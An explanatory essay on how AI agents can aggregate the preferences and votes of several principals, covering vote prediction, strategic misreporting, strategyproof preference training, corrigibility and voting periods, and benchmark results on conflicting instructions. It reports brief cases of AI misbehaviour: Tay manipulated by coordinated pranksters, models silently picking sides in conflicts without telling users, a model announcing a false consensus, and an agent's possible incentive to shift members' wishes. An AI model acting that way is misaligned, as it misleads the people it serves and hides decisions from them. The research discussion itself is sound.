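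The work that followed has relied less on votes. 412 Food Rescue's software platform, Food Rescue Hero, now suggests recipients for each donation. In the article *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, one of the platform's directors, names the time since an organisation's last donation as one of the factors and stresses that people make the decisions, but doesn't mention predicted votes. Alexandros Psomas, who worked on WeBuildAI, later helped to automate a similar programme in Indiana, which finds food banks for truckloads of rejected food. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the rule the programme has used since April 2024. The system finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less food per person served. The rule is simple to explain and comes with a proof that no driver will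 travel more than three times the length of the shortest route through a food bank. A developer can't offer such guarantees when the decision depends on votes predicted by 23 fitted models.

### Predicting votes, then holding them

Predicted votes can also help design a proposal that real people then vote on. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with an investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Four players play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. The players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

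Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A second AI system then searched for the sharing rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under that rule and a rival, and voted on which to use in a final round for more money. The researchers added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process. The final rule won a majority of the votes against each rival:

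| Rival rule | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
| Players are paid in proportion to the coins they put in | 60.8% |
| Players are paid in proportion to the fraction of their coins they put in | 54.5% |
| A rule designed with simulated players who only maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |

The last comparison shows the value of learning from real behaviour. When the players' incomes were unequal, the rule designed for self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poorer ones, who formed a majority. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less to share, and the rule lost the vote. The winning rule rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half.

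This is stronger evidence than the Moral Machine tests provide, because thousands of real votes could have proved the predictions wrong. The votes partly did so when incomes were most unequal. In that case, the AI-designed rule got only 47.4 percent against its closest rival, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The percentages also pool votes from many groups, so they don't show how often the rule won within a group of four. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by several of the same researchers, lists accurate models of human preferences among the field's open challenges and warns that results from simulated people are only as valid as the simulation's fit to real data.

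The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses predicted votes to help a group agree on a text. Members write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chooses among them with a voting rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. *Generative Social Choice* notes that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The process as a whole can therefore produce acceptable drafts, though good writing may explain part of the result. An error in the predicted votes does less harm here than in the car or the food service, because the members see the draft and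 can object.

### Stating preferences or showing them

A system can learn what someone wants from their choices or from a written description. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 used either the choices or the instructions to predict what that participant would pick in 13 new pairs.

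| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| Thirteen earlier choices | 74% |

Two well-chosen earlier choices were as useful as the instructions people wrote. The problem seems to be what people write, because accuracy rose to 73 percent when Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar. Both models are now out of date, but a better model might not help much. A standard economic formula with one measure of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75 percent, which suggests that the data or people's inconsistency limits accuracy.

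Claude made its errors mainly on difficult questions. When it had a person's earlier choices, it got 99 percent of the easy questions right but only about 70 percent of the others. It also did worse with people who showed the Allais effects, in which someone's preference between two gambles flips after a change that shouldn't matter under standard theory. Each additional effect a person showed lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when Claude had the person's choices and by 4.1 points when it had their instructions.

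The results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. When the two methods differed in accuracy, 56 percent of participants had picked the better one for them, which is not reliably better than guessing. An agent with both kinds of information also needs a way to handle conflicts between them. Claude followed the written instructions in 67 percent of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent, so the predicted vote for a member could depend on which company's model the committee uses, even with the same information.

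Ellis and Huang scored both methods against people's later choices, which gives earlier choices an advantage. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, a system that copies the mistake gets credit for it. WeBuildAI found a similar pattern but also asked people which model they endorsed. Among the 14 participants with complete results, models learned from comparisons predicted 83 percent of new answers on average, and rules participants wrote themselves predicted 78 percent. Ten of the 15 people asked to choose between the two preferred the learned model. One of the other five kept his own rule, even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 percent, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and not from a series of individual cases.

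### From individual predictions to a majority

An agent can misread some members and still name the right winner, but the narrower the margin, the fewer mistakes it can afford. Suppose a committee of five chooses between A and B, and the agent predicts each vote separately, with the same chance of being right each time. Its chance of naming the true winner is then:

| Actual vote | Each prediction 74% accurate | Each prediction 90% accurate |
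|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 89% | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 78% | 95% |
| 3 to 2 | 61% | 78% |

If the agent's predictions were only as accurate as those made from earlier choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment, it would do only moderately better than a coin toss at predicting the result of a three-to-two vote. Even with 90 percent accuracy for each member, it would get more than a fifth of such results wrong.

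In a large population, errors of this kind largely cancel out. If 60 percent of people prefer A and the agent is right about 74 percent of each side, it predicts 54.8 percent for A, so the margin shrinks but the winner stays the same. The danger comes from errors that favour one side. Suppose A is the more conventional choice, and the agent tends to assume that people are conventional. It correctly identifies 90 percent of A's supporters but only 60 percent of B's. If A's true support is $p$, the agent predicts

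$$0.9p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.5p,$$

which passes 50 percent as soon as $p$ passes 20 percent. With true support of 40 percent, the agent predicts that A will win with 60 percent. It is right about 72 percent of individuals and wrong about the majority, and adding more people wouldn't help.

Language models may be prone to this error because they can do fairly well by predicting what a typical person would say. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude reached 65 percent accuracy with no information about the individual, and seeing 13 of the person's choices added only 9 percentage points. If three of a committee's five members were unusual, an agent that relied on typical preferences would predict a unanimous vote and confidently name the wrong winner.

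Predictions about whole populations can also be inaccurate. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, used language models with profiles built from survey data to estimate how different groups would respond to policy proposals, then searched for wording that would increase agreement. The chosen wording won more agreement from the simulated public, but the simulation matched the baseline survey results poorly. The thesis therefore treats its results as a way to screen proposals rather than a forecast of public opinion.

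A committee can check its own agent more directly by having members vote on a random sample of the decisions the agent has made for them and comparing each vote with the agent's prediction. They should count the errors separately for each member and each direction, since a single accuracy figure would hide the kind of bias that reverses a majority. The agent can also ask for a real vote whenever it predicts a close result, but this won't catch cases where it wrongly predicts that everyone will agree.

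## False reports and other ways to sway the count

Members of a group can sometimes gain by misleading an agent about what they want. One person with their own agent has little reason to lie, because the agent is trying to give that person what they want. In a group, each member wants their own favourite to win while the agent tries to serve everyone, so a false report can get a member a better result.

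### When honest voting is safe

With two options, majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie. If a member who prefers A votes for B, the result either stays the same or moves towards B. So voting honestly is at least as good as lying, whatever the other members do. Economists call a rule with this property strategyproof.

With three options, a member can benefit from lying about their ranking. In the committee whose majorities run in a cycle, two members rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Suppose the agent follows Black's proposal and uses the Borda count only to resolve cycles.

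| Fifth member's ballot | Result |
|---|---|
| C, A, B (honest) | The majorities form a cycle, and B wins the Borda count |
| A, C, B (false) | A beats B and C by three to two each, and wins |

The fifth member likes B least, so the lie replaces their worst outcome with A, their second choice. The same lie can also help them under a maximal lottery. Honest ballots give A a 60 percent chance of winning and B and C 20 percent each, while the false ballot makes A certain to win. The member gains if they value A more than the average of B and C.

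Lying is risky for someone who has misjudged the others. If the two B supporters actually rank the options C, B, A, the fifth member's honest ballot elects C, their favourite, while the false one elects A. An agent that shows members a running tally makes it easier for them to work out which lies would help them.

A better voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule involves no chance, lets at least three options win and accepts any ranking, either one member is a dictator or someone can sometimes gain by lying. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule can guarantee that no one gains by lying only if it is a random mixture of rules that allow just two outcomes and rules that leave the choice to one member.

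Some of these mixtures are reasonable. The agent could pick a member at random and choose that member's favorite option, or pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. But neither method reliably follows the majority. In the original committee, where three members rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the first method picks A only 60 percent of the time and the second only two times in three.

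### Learning from what people do

People can also mislead a machine through their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a model in which several people demonstrate what they like, and a machine infers their preferences and acts to maximise their total reward. That aim differs from following the majority, but it creates a similar incentive to lie.

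A machine might set a room's temperature to the average of what two people choose. If one chooses 18 degrees, the other can get the 22 they want by choosing 26. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that finds misleading demonstrations of this kind in a small grid world, where the machine used a standard method to infer rewards from movements. The second person did best by being honest when the two people's tastes overlapped, but did better by taking a misleading route when their tastes had little in common.

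But the person who chooses 26 degrees has to sit in a hot room while doing it. The "bandit" version of the model, named after slot machines, uses this cost to keep people honest. Each person operates the machine $T$ times and receives the reward of the option they pick each time. The machine then makes one final choice. Let $R$ be the reward from a person's favourite option and $\Delta$ the gap between it and their next best. Someone who picks their favourite less than a share $\gamma$ of the time loses more than $(1-\gamma)T\Delta$, and influencing the final choice can't gain them more than $R$. Such a strategy is therefore always worse than honesty when

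$$T > \frac{R}{(1-\gamma)\Delta}.$$

Suppose the machine treats each person's most frequent pick as their vote and chooses the option with the most votes. To cast a false vote, a person has to pick something other than their favourite at least half the time. This loses them more than they could gain from the final choice once $T > 2R/\Delta$, where $T$ is the number of turns, $R$ is the value of their favourite, and $\Delta$ is the gap in value between their favourite and the next best option. If the favourite is worth 10 and the next best 9, $T$ must exceed 20. If the machine will repeat its final choice a hundred times, $T$ must exceed 2,000.

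In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) call an arrangement "collegial" when people earn enough of the rewards through their own actions. In a single decision with whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least 1 and can gain at most 10 from the machine's choice. If people care more than ten times as much about the direct result of their own action as about the machine's choice, no one benefits from lying, whatever rule the machine uses. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that people care only about the outcome, so a false ballot carries no direct penalty.

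Even a smaller penalty for false votes makes them worthwhile less often. Suppose three people vote on three options, ties are broken at random, and each person's rewards for the three options add up to 1. If the other two vote for different options and neither is your favourite, an honest vote creates a three-way tie, which is worth one third to you on average. If you receive only the winning option's reward, you gain by voting for your second choice when it is worth more than one third, which is true of a third of all possible sets of rewards. If you also receive the reward of whatever you vote for, your second choice has to be worth more than the midpoint between one third and your favourite's value, which is true of only a ninth.

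The approach suits a robot that people operate in their daily work better than it suits a committee's ballot. The protection also weakens as the machine takes over more of the work, because people's own actions matter less to them. Honest demonstrations may also show only people's favourites. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. To address this, Fickinger and colleagues also propose carrying out each option only the first time a person picks it, so that people work down their rankings.

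### Training that resists strategic annotators

Annotators have a similar opportunity in preference training. An and Du describe them as an electorate that may want to steer the model, and argue that developers should choose incentives, sampling and voting rules that still work when annotators try to do so.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two responses. The first response is worth 0.5 to each annotator, and the second is worth 0.75 to one and nothing to the other. Training for the highest total chooses the first response, by 1 to 0.75. But if the annotator who likes the second response answers as though everything mattered three times as much to them, the second response wins by 2.25 to 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under one existing training method, a single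 strategic annotator can in the worst case reduce total welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing.

Removing every incentive to report falsely also limits the welfare a method can guarantee. A proof based on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that with $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, or a fifth with five annotators.

Their own method therefore leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of a response, then takes the median weight for each feature. Exaggeration affects a median less than an average. If five members want spending limits of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500, the last can raise the average from $300 to $1,200 by claiming to want $5,000, but the median stays at $300. Because the weights are estimates, the method evaluates each policy using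 the least favourable median consistent with the data.

With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, the loss of welfare is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

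The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as more annotators are added. The second term comes from limited data and grows with the number of annotators. To keep the second term constant, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in all. The factor $k$ remains in the guarantee even when all the annotators agree.

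For majority deference, the first term matters less because the average isn't the target. Feffer and colleagues found that when there are two camps, using the median produces the result the larger camp wants. A bigger limitation is the assumption that the model can adjust each feature independently. It might be able to vary formality and length separately, but adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

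Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, divide the problem into two-way questions. They prove that a majority vote on each question is strategyproof if each member's utility is a weighted sum of known features and members care about the total effect of all the answers. Letting a randomly chosen member decide each question is also strategyproof. The random method can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. But the loss was limited in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and the Moral Machine dilemmas.

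The questions have to be separate. Suppose the committee in the cycle votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C. Honest voting leads to C. But if one of the two members who rank A first votes for B in the first round, B wins and then beats C. This member gets their second choice instead of their last by voting against their favourite.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that standard training approaches a strategyproof rule when annotators answer consistently. This seems to contradict the warnings about the Borda count, but the result assumes that the model chooses between two responses with exactly the probabilities implied by their fitted scores. Stronger optimisation makes the model almost certain to choose a response with even a small lead, so exaggeration becomes worthwhile again.

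Two other proposals resist manipulation but give up majority rule. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers questions whose answers a platform can check later, such as whether a road was congested. Workers report probabilities, and the platform cuts each worker's weight in proportion to their squared error. Someone who is 60 percent sure of congestion expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60 percent and 0.28 if they report 80 percent, so they expect to lose less weight by reporting honestly. The platform's average error also approaches that of the best worker over time, which a median doesn't guarantee. But this method protects only against workers who want influence or pay, not those who want a particular answer. It also can't settle disagreements about what people want, because no later measurement can show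 who was right.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how much a group can gain by lying. Under the strictest version of its condition, a group that makes up 20 percent of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above 20 percent. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both fail even the weakest version, which lets a group make its favourite certain only if that group is the whole population. Majority deference must fail it too, since a 60 percent majority should get its way every time. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable version that moves towards the Condorcet winner but becomes less proportional as it does.

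### Changing the voters, their wishes or the rule

A vote can produce an unfair result even if every ballot is honest. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) criticises social choice research for concentrating on false ballots, when people can also sway the result by changing whose views are counted, what those people want or how a system combines their views.

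A designer can change who counts by giving votes only to likely allies, and an outsider can do it by telling opponents the wrong voting date. Baum also imagines a country that builds a powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country could then kill the first country's population, and the system would follow the survivors because its instruction gives it no reason to object. A committee faces milder versions of this problem. It can protect itself by settling its membership before a dispute arises and by not letting one side change it alone.

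Influence over what people want is harder to police, because it includes education and honest persuasion. Baum argues that a system needs a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad. That standard can't come from the group's combined values, because it helps determine what those values are. Baum suggests public debate, journalism and law enforcement as partial remedies. For a single vote, a committee can at least have both sides approve the wording of the question. It should also watch the agent, which may have an incentive to change what members want.

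A designer who wants a particular result can also search among defensible voting rules for one that produces it. In the committee's cycle, someone who knew the ballots could get B by arguing for the Borda count, or C by arguing for a vote on A against B first. Fixing the rule before anyone knows the ballots guards against this. Hackers could still alter the count, so members should be able to check the recorded ballots themselves.

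Baum also suggests limiting what a vote can decide. A system could mainly maximise people's experienced welfare and follow their combined values only where doing so would not reduce that welfare much. Manipulating the vote would then do less harm, but the system would no longer defer to the majority on the decisions with the most at stake.

### Duplicate voters and control of the agenda

Someone who can't persuade other voters may be able to add fake ones. In the original committee, A leads B by three to two, so two fake members who vote for B would reverse the result. In an open poll that splits 520 to 480, 41 fake accounts would be enough. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016, suffered a similar attack. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours, and Fickinger and colleagues attribute this to how extreme and how numerous the pranksters' messages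 were. They suggest the attack wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

Verified accounts with one vote each are the natural defence, though they make it harder to collect feedback from anonymous users. AI systems would be a harder problem if they could vote, because their owners could make many copies of them. One successful attack could also change the values of every copy, which Baum considers a possible reason to deny AI systems votes.

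Whoever controls the agenda can change the result without adding or altering a vote. When people vote in stages, whoever sets the order has an advantage. Having everyone rank all the options on one ballot removes it, but someone still has to draw up the list. If that person leaves A off the original committee's ballot, B wins unanimously. Members can prevent this by letting anyone add an option before voting starts. Under a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, a frivolous addition does little harm, because a new option can displace that winner only if a majority prefers it to that winner.

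## Instructions from several people, given over time

Unlike a ballot, most instructions to a shared agent come with no fixed list of options and no set moment when counting starts. Members write to the agent on different days, answer one another and change their minds. The agent has to work out which messages are votes on the same question and which ones replace an earlier group decision.

### Five votes or one change of mind

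Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets the people in charge correct, redirect or shut it down, and helps them do so. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility an AI model's one overriding goal. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms allows the principal, meaning whoever is in charge, to be one human or a group. But Potham and Harms leave team oversight and democratic governance to long-term research. For the nearer future, they propose a test in which a single principal gives an instruction that conflicts with an earlier one, to see whether the model follows the new one.

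This rule works well for one person. Suppose someone tells a household robot on Monday to keep the house clean all week, and on Tuesday to cook dinner. The instructions are compatible, so the robot follows both and cleans up after dinner. If the same person says on Wednesday to leave the mess alone, that replaces Monday's instruction. The robot can't follow only instructions given in the present, because every instruction is in the past by the time it acts.

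For a committee the same rule goes wrong. Suppose the five members speak in turn and ask for A, A, A, A and B. One person who said all this would have changed their mind, and the agent should do B, perhaps after checking. Five people who said it have voted four to one for A. An agent that obeyed the latest instruction would do B, and it would have done A if the same people had spoken in reverse order. It would violate two reasonable criteria:

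- *Majority rule:* the agent does what most members vote for.
- *Indifference to order:* if members vote at roughly the same time, it doesn't matter who speaks first.

If three members want A, two want B, and they speak in random order, a system that obeys the last speaker will choose B 40 percent of the time. Obeying a member picked at random would give the same odds, but when the last speaker decides, members can try to speak last.

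A better approach is to group instructions into voting periods. The agent counts each member once per period, regardless of the order of messages, and a later period's result overrides an earlier one where they conflict. Messages belong to the same period if the members mean them as parts of one collective decision, as when people vote at different hours in the same election. For a single person, each instruction is its own period, so a new instruction still overrides earlier ones where they conflict.

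Members can also change their minds before a period ends. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote for A, and then Ana and Ben switch to B. Three of the five messages favour A, but two of the three members now favour B. The agent therefore has to know who sent each message, so that it can count only each person's latest vote and ignore the order in which different people voted.

### When a vote closes and who can reopen it

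Someone still has to decide where a period begins and ends. If the committee is split three to two for A and the agent stops counting after the first three replies, B wins 30 percent of the time when members reply in random order. If the agent waits for everybody, one silent member can block the decision. With two options, the agent can safely stop once three of the five members have chosen the same one, unless somebody might still switch. Otherwise, it needs a deadline that the members know in advance, and it does not count replies that arrive after it.

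The power to call a new vote matters as much. Suppose any member can call one, and a majority of those who take part decides. B's two supporters never miss a vote, while each of A's three supporters misses one in ten. B then wins only when at least two of A's supporters are away, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. But if B's supporters call 25 votes, they have a 51 percent chance of winning at least one. The committee can prevent this by requiring three votes to reverse a decision, however many people take part. Under that rule, though, a decision most members no longer support may survive because too few of them turn up. Letting only the chair call votes carries a similar risk, since the chair may like the old decision.

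The agent could also drop the periods and keep a running tally of each member's latest view. This satisfies both criteria. But if one member of a three-to-two majority switched sides, the decision would reverse at once, possibly halfway through the work. The tally would also include outdated views whenever members changed their minds without telling the agent.

While a vote is open, the natural default is to keep following the last completed decision and avoid steps that would be hard to undo. Potham and Harms similarly want a corrigible model to ask for guidance before irreversible or ambiguous actions. But waiting can favor one side. If the committee is voting on whether to book a venue and the offer expires at noon, an agent that waits until evening gives the opponents what they want. Requests to stop raise the same problem. Pausing whenever one member asks is an easy way to protect against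 mistakes, but if the pause has no time limit, every member has a veto.

### Passing every question and defeating most members

A series of votes can leave most members worse off than they would like, even when each vote is clear. Suppose the committee votes separately on three permissions for its agent.

| Members | Send emails | Spend money | Edit the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
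| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | No | Yes |
| Fourth and fifth | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every permission passes by three to two. But the first three members each lose on two of the three questions, so a majority of the committee loses on most of the questions. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976.

If members care equally about the three questions, the first three members would rather grant no permissions than all of them. A single vote on the whole package would therefore fail by three to two, although each permission passes by the same margin when voted on separately. The committee could grant the permissions one by one and then vote to withdraw all three, and an agent that lets later votes override earlier ones would have to comply each time. No package is stable, because any package that leaves out a permission loses to the same package with that permission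 added, and the full package loses to the empty one. This is a majority cycle, but it is easy to miss because each separate vote has only two options.

The paradox can't occur if the winning sides average at least 75 percent of the vote, because more than half the members can lose on more than half the questions only if more than a quarter of all the individual votes are on the losing side. In the example, the winning sides average 60 percent. An agent that keeps a record of the votes could check this average and warn the committee when the same people keep losing narrow votes.

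Voting on packages avoids the mismatch between the parts and the whole, but it quickly becomes impractical as questions are added. Three yes-or-no questions make eight packages, and ten make 1,024. Package voting is also unnecessary when the questions are largely unrelated, because each decision then has majority support and nobody gets an unwanted combination. Permissions for one agent are a harder case because an agent that can both spend money and send emails can do things that neither permission allows alone.

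### Votes on reasons and votes on actions

A related problem appears when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. Suppose the committee agrees that its agent should buy a piece of software if and only if it is secure and affordable.

| Members | Secure? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Yes | No | No |
| One | No | Yes | No |
| One | No | No | No |
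| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of the five members think the software is secure, three think it is affordable, and three think the agent shouldn't buy it, so the majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for linked questions like these, no rule, majority voting included, can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all members alike, decide every question by the same standard, and always give a complete and consistent result.

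The agent must therefore choose which votes to obey. An agent meant to do what most members want would count the last column and not buy. But if the committee's aim is to judge the software correctly, voting on the conditions can work better. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the software meets both conditions, voting on the conditions approves it 70 percent of the time, while voting directly on buying approves it only 48 percent of the time. If the software meets just one condition, voting on the conditions does worse, wrongly approving it 14 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the direct vote.

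An agent may make this choice without anyone noticing. It collects votes on reasons if it breaks a task into steps and asks the committee about each one, and votes on the action if it presents a finished plan.

### When members expect different things

So far the members have disagreed mainly about what to do. They may also disagree about what will happen, which affects how much weight an efficient agent gives each of them over time. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study an agent whose policy is Pareto-optimal, so no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges the policies by their own beliefs.

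If all the principals share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi says that such an agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Critch and Russell prove that this fails when beliefs differ. At each step, the agent must instead maximise

$$\sum_j w_j \, P_j(\text{observations} \mid \text{actions}) \; E_j[U_j].$$

Here $w_j$ is principal $j$'s starting weight. The next term is the probability, under $j$'s original beliefs, of what the agent has since observed, given the actions it took. The last term is the utility $j$ would now expect from an action, based on $j$'s own beliefs. The agent thus shifts weight towards principals whose predictions come true.

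Their example is a bet over a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. The agent could instead promise the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each would then expect $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer the bet.

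The formula gives the same result. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake turns out red, Alice's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and Bob's becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Giving Alice the cake scores $0.45 \times 30 = 13.5$, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. Fixed weights can't reproduce the bet, because they give the same division whatever the cake's colour. Bob gets the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, they split it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and Alice gets all of it if her weight is above two thirds.

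The same arithmetic would soon make votes in a committee unequal. Suppose all five members start with equal weight, and something happens that A's three supporters had thought 40 percent likely and B's two supporters had thought 80 percent likely. The three now have a combined weight of $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ and the two have $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, so the minority outweighs the majority. After five such events, each of B's supporters counts 32 times as much as each of A's. The new weights apply to every later decision, including those unrelated to the predictions.

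People who predict well get extra weight because of bets that everyone would have accepted in advance, which doesn't mean they deserve more influence. The case for those bets is also weaker than it looks. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour of the cake, while the split produces 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. An outsider who thought red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet, which is less than the 20 they would each get from splitting.

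The theorem also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs, still disagree, and settle the agent's policy at the start. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case where principals keep active control, as a committee with regular votes does. Suppose all five members vote for a bet and three lose it. The three can call another vote and cancel the payment, and an agent that lets later decisions override earlier ones must obey. Members who foresee this have no reason to rely on the bet. A committee therefore can't have both the efficiency in the theorem and an unrestricted right to reverse its decisions.

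Members can still benefit from good forecasters without giving them extra votes. The agent could rely more on people with better forecasting records when it estimates what a plan will cost, and then count everyone's vote equally on whether the plan is worth the cost.

### Ranked roles and users of equal standing

The rules that AI developers publish mostly rank principals, the parties an AI takes instructions from. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, ranks Anthropic, businesses and users, in that order. It also specifies how a large group can act as a single principal, by defining Anthropic's decisions as those its official decision-making processes produce. A committee does the same on a small scale when it sets its voting periods and voting rule in advance.

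OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, *Position, Role or Label?*, 2026). This ranking settles conflicts between roles, but not between users in the same role. A business can add its own rule for those, such as a majority vote. Some systems rank the users too. *Harness-MU* (2026) gives each user a fixed authority score. If a user with a score of 10 wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely" and another with a score of 4 wants "Best regards", the system uses "Yours sincerely". It still follows the lower-ranked user's other requests if they are compatible, such as a request for bullet points.

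### How current models handle conflicting instructions

Most tests also measure whether models respect a ranking. In the main tests by Yang and colleagues, only the scheduling task gives all users equal weight. The model must find a meeting time that suits every required person, and it may have to ask for missing information. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1 percent of the time, with 85.2 percent when participants disclosed their availability fully and 75 percent when they disclosed only part of it. Some weaker models finished too early. Llama-3-70B, for example, sometimes announced a consensus although one participant had said they couldn't come. These results are useful evidence of how well models track what several people have said, but they don't show whether models can follow a majority, because the meeting has to suit everyone.

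Laddha and colleagues come closer to a test of majority rule. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions from up to five sources: an operator's policy, a configuration file, a user, a tool's output and a saved note. In some trials the sources formed two camps of unequal size. Of the replies that followed either camp, 66 to 75 percent followed the larger one, depending on the model and on whether its reasoning mode was on. A model that followed one instruction at random would side with the larger camp 60 percent of the time in a three-to-two split and 80 percent in a four-to-one split, so these models don't seem to be choosing by how many sources agree. There is no strong reason why they should, since a file and a tool's output aren't people whose preferences could be counted.

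The order of the instructions had a large effect. The first of two conflicting lines won 72 to 95 percent of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63 percent of the time when the same lines were in separate messages. A committee's result could therefore depend on whether software passes its members' requests to the model together or one by one, which indifference to order rules out.

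Users may not find out about a conflict. In the trials with two conflicting sources, at most 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one source mentioned the conflict or hedged, judging by keywords. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found similar behaviour in five small and mid-sized models given pairs of opposing personas with equal authority. The models often acknowledged the conflict when asked directly but didn't mention it when they carried out a task. Some apparent compromises leaned towards one side.

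Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked who gets to choose the rule for combining people's preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each had to recommend one of five options to two people who had both rated all five. In the main cases, one option had the highest total rating, and a different one had the highest minimum rating. In one example, the two people rated one option 1 and 9 and another 4 and 4. The first option has the higher total, but it leaves one person less happy than either would be with the second.

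| What the users told the model | How often it picked an option |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who chooses the rule | 93 to 98% |
| The users will decide how to trade off their preferences | Almost never |
| The model may choose a reasonable method | 100% |

When the users kept the choice of rule, the models almost always explained which method led to which option and asked which one to use. When the users handed over the choice, the models disagreed. In the example, GPT and Qwen chose the higher total and Claude chose the even ratings. In a test with real film ratings that left open who should choose the rule, Claude picked the option with the higher total 40.5 percent of the time and Qwen did so 86 percent of the time. Repeating an identical prompt changed the answer in 8 to 20 percent of cases. All three models applied either rule without error when told which one to use. These results suggest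 that a committee should write its voting rule into the agent's instructions. Du's experiment can't show whether models defer to a majority, because two people who disagree don't have one.

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI assistant lets a group's later decisions replace earlier ones. It draws on 50 real Chinese group chats, with about 80,000 messages, in which an AI assistant took part. In one chat, a group planning a trip agreed to leave on 1 May, then approved a member's suggestion to leave on 30 April to avoid the rush. When someone later asked the assistant for a reminder about tickets and costs, a good answer had to use the new date, although nothing in the request indicated that the date had changed.

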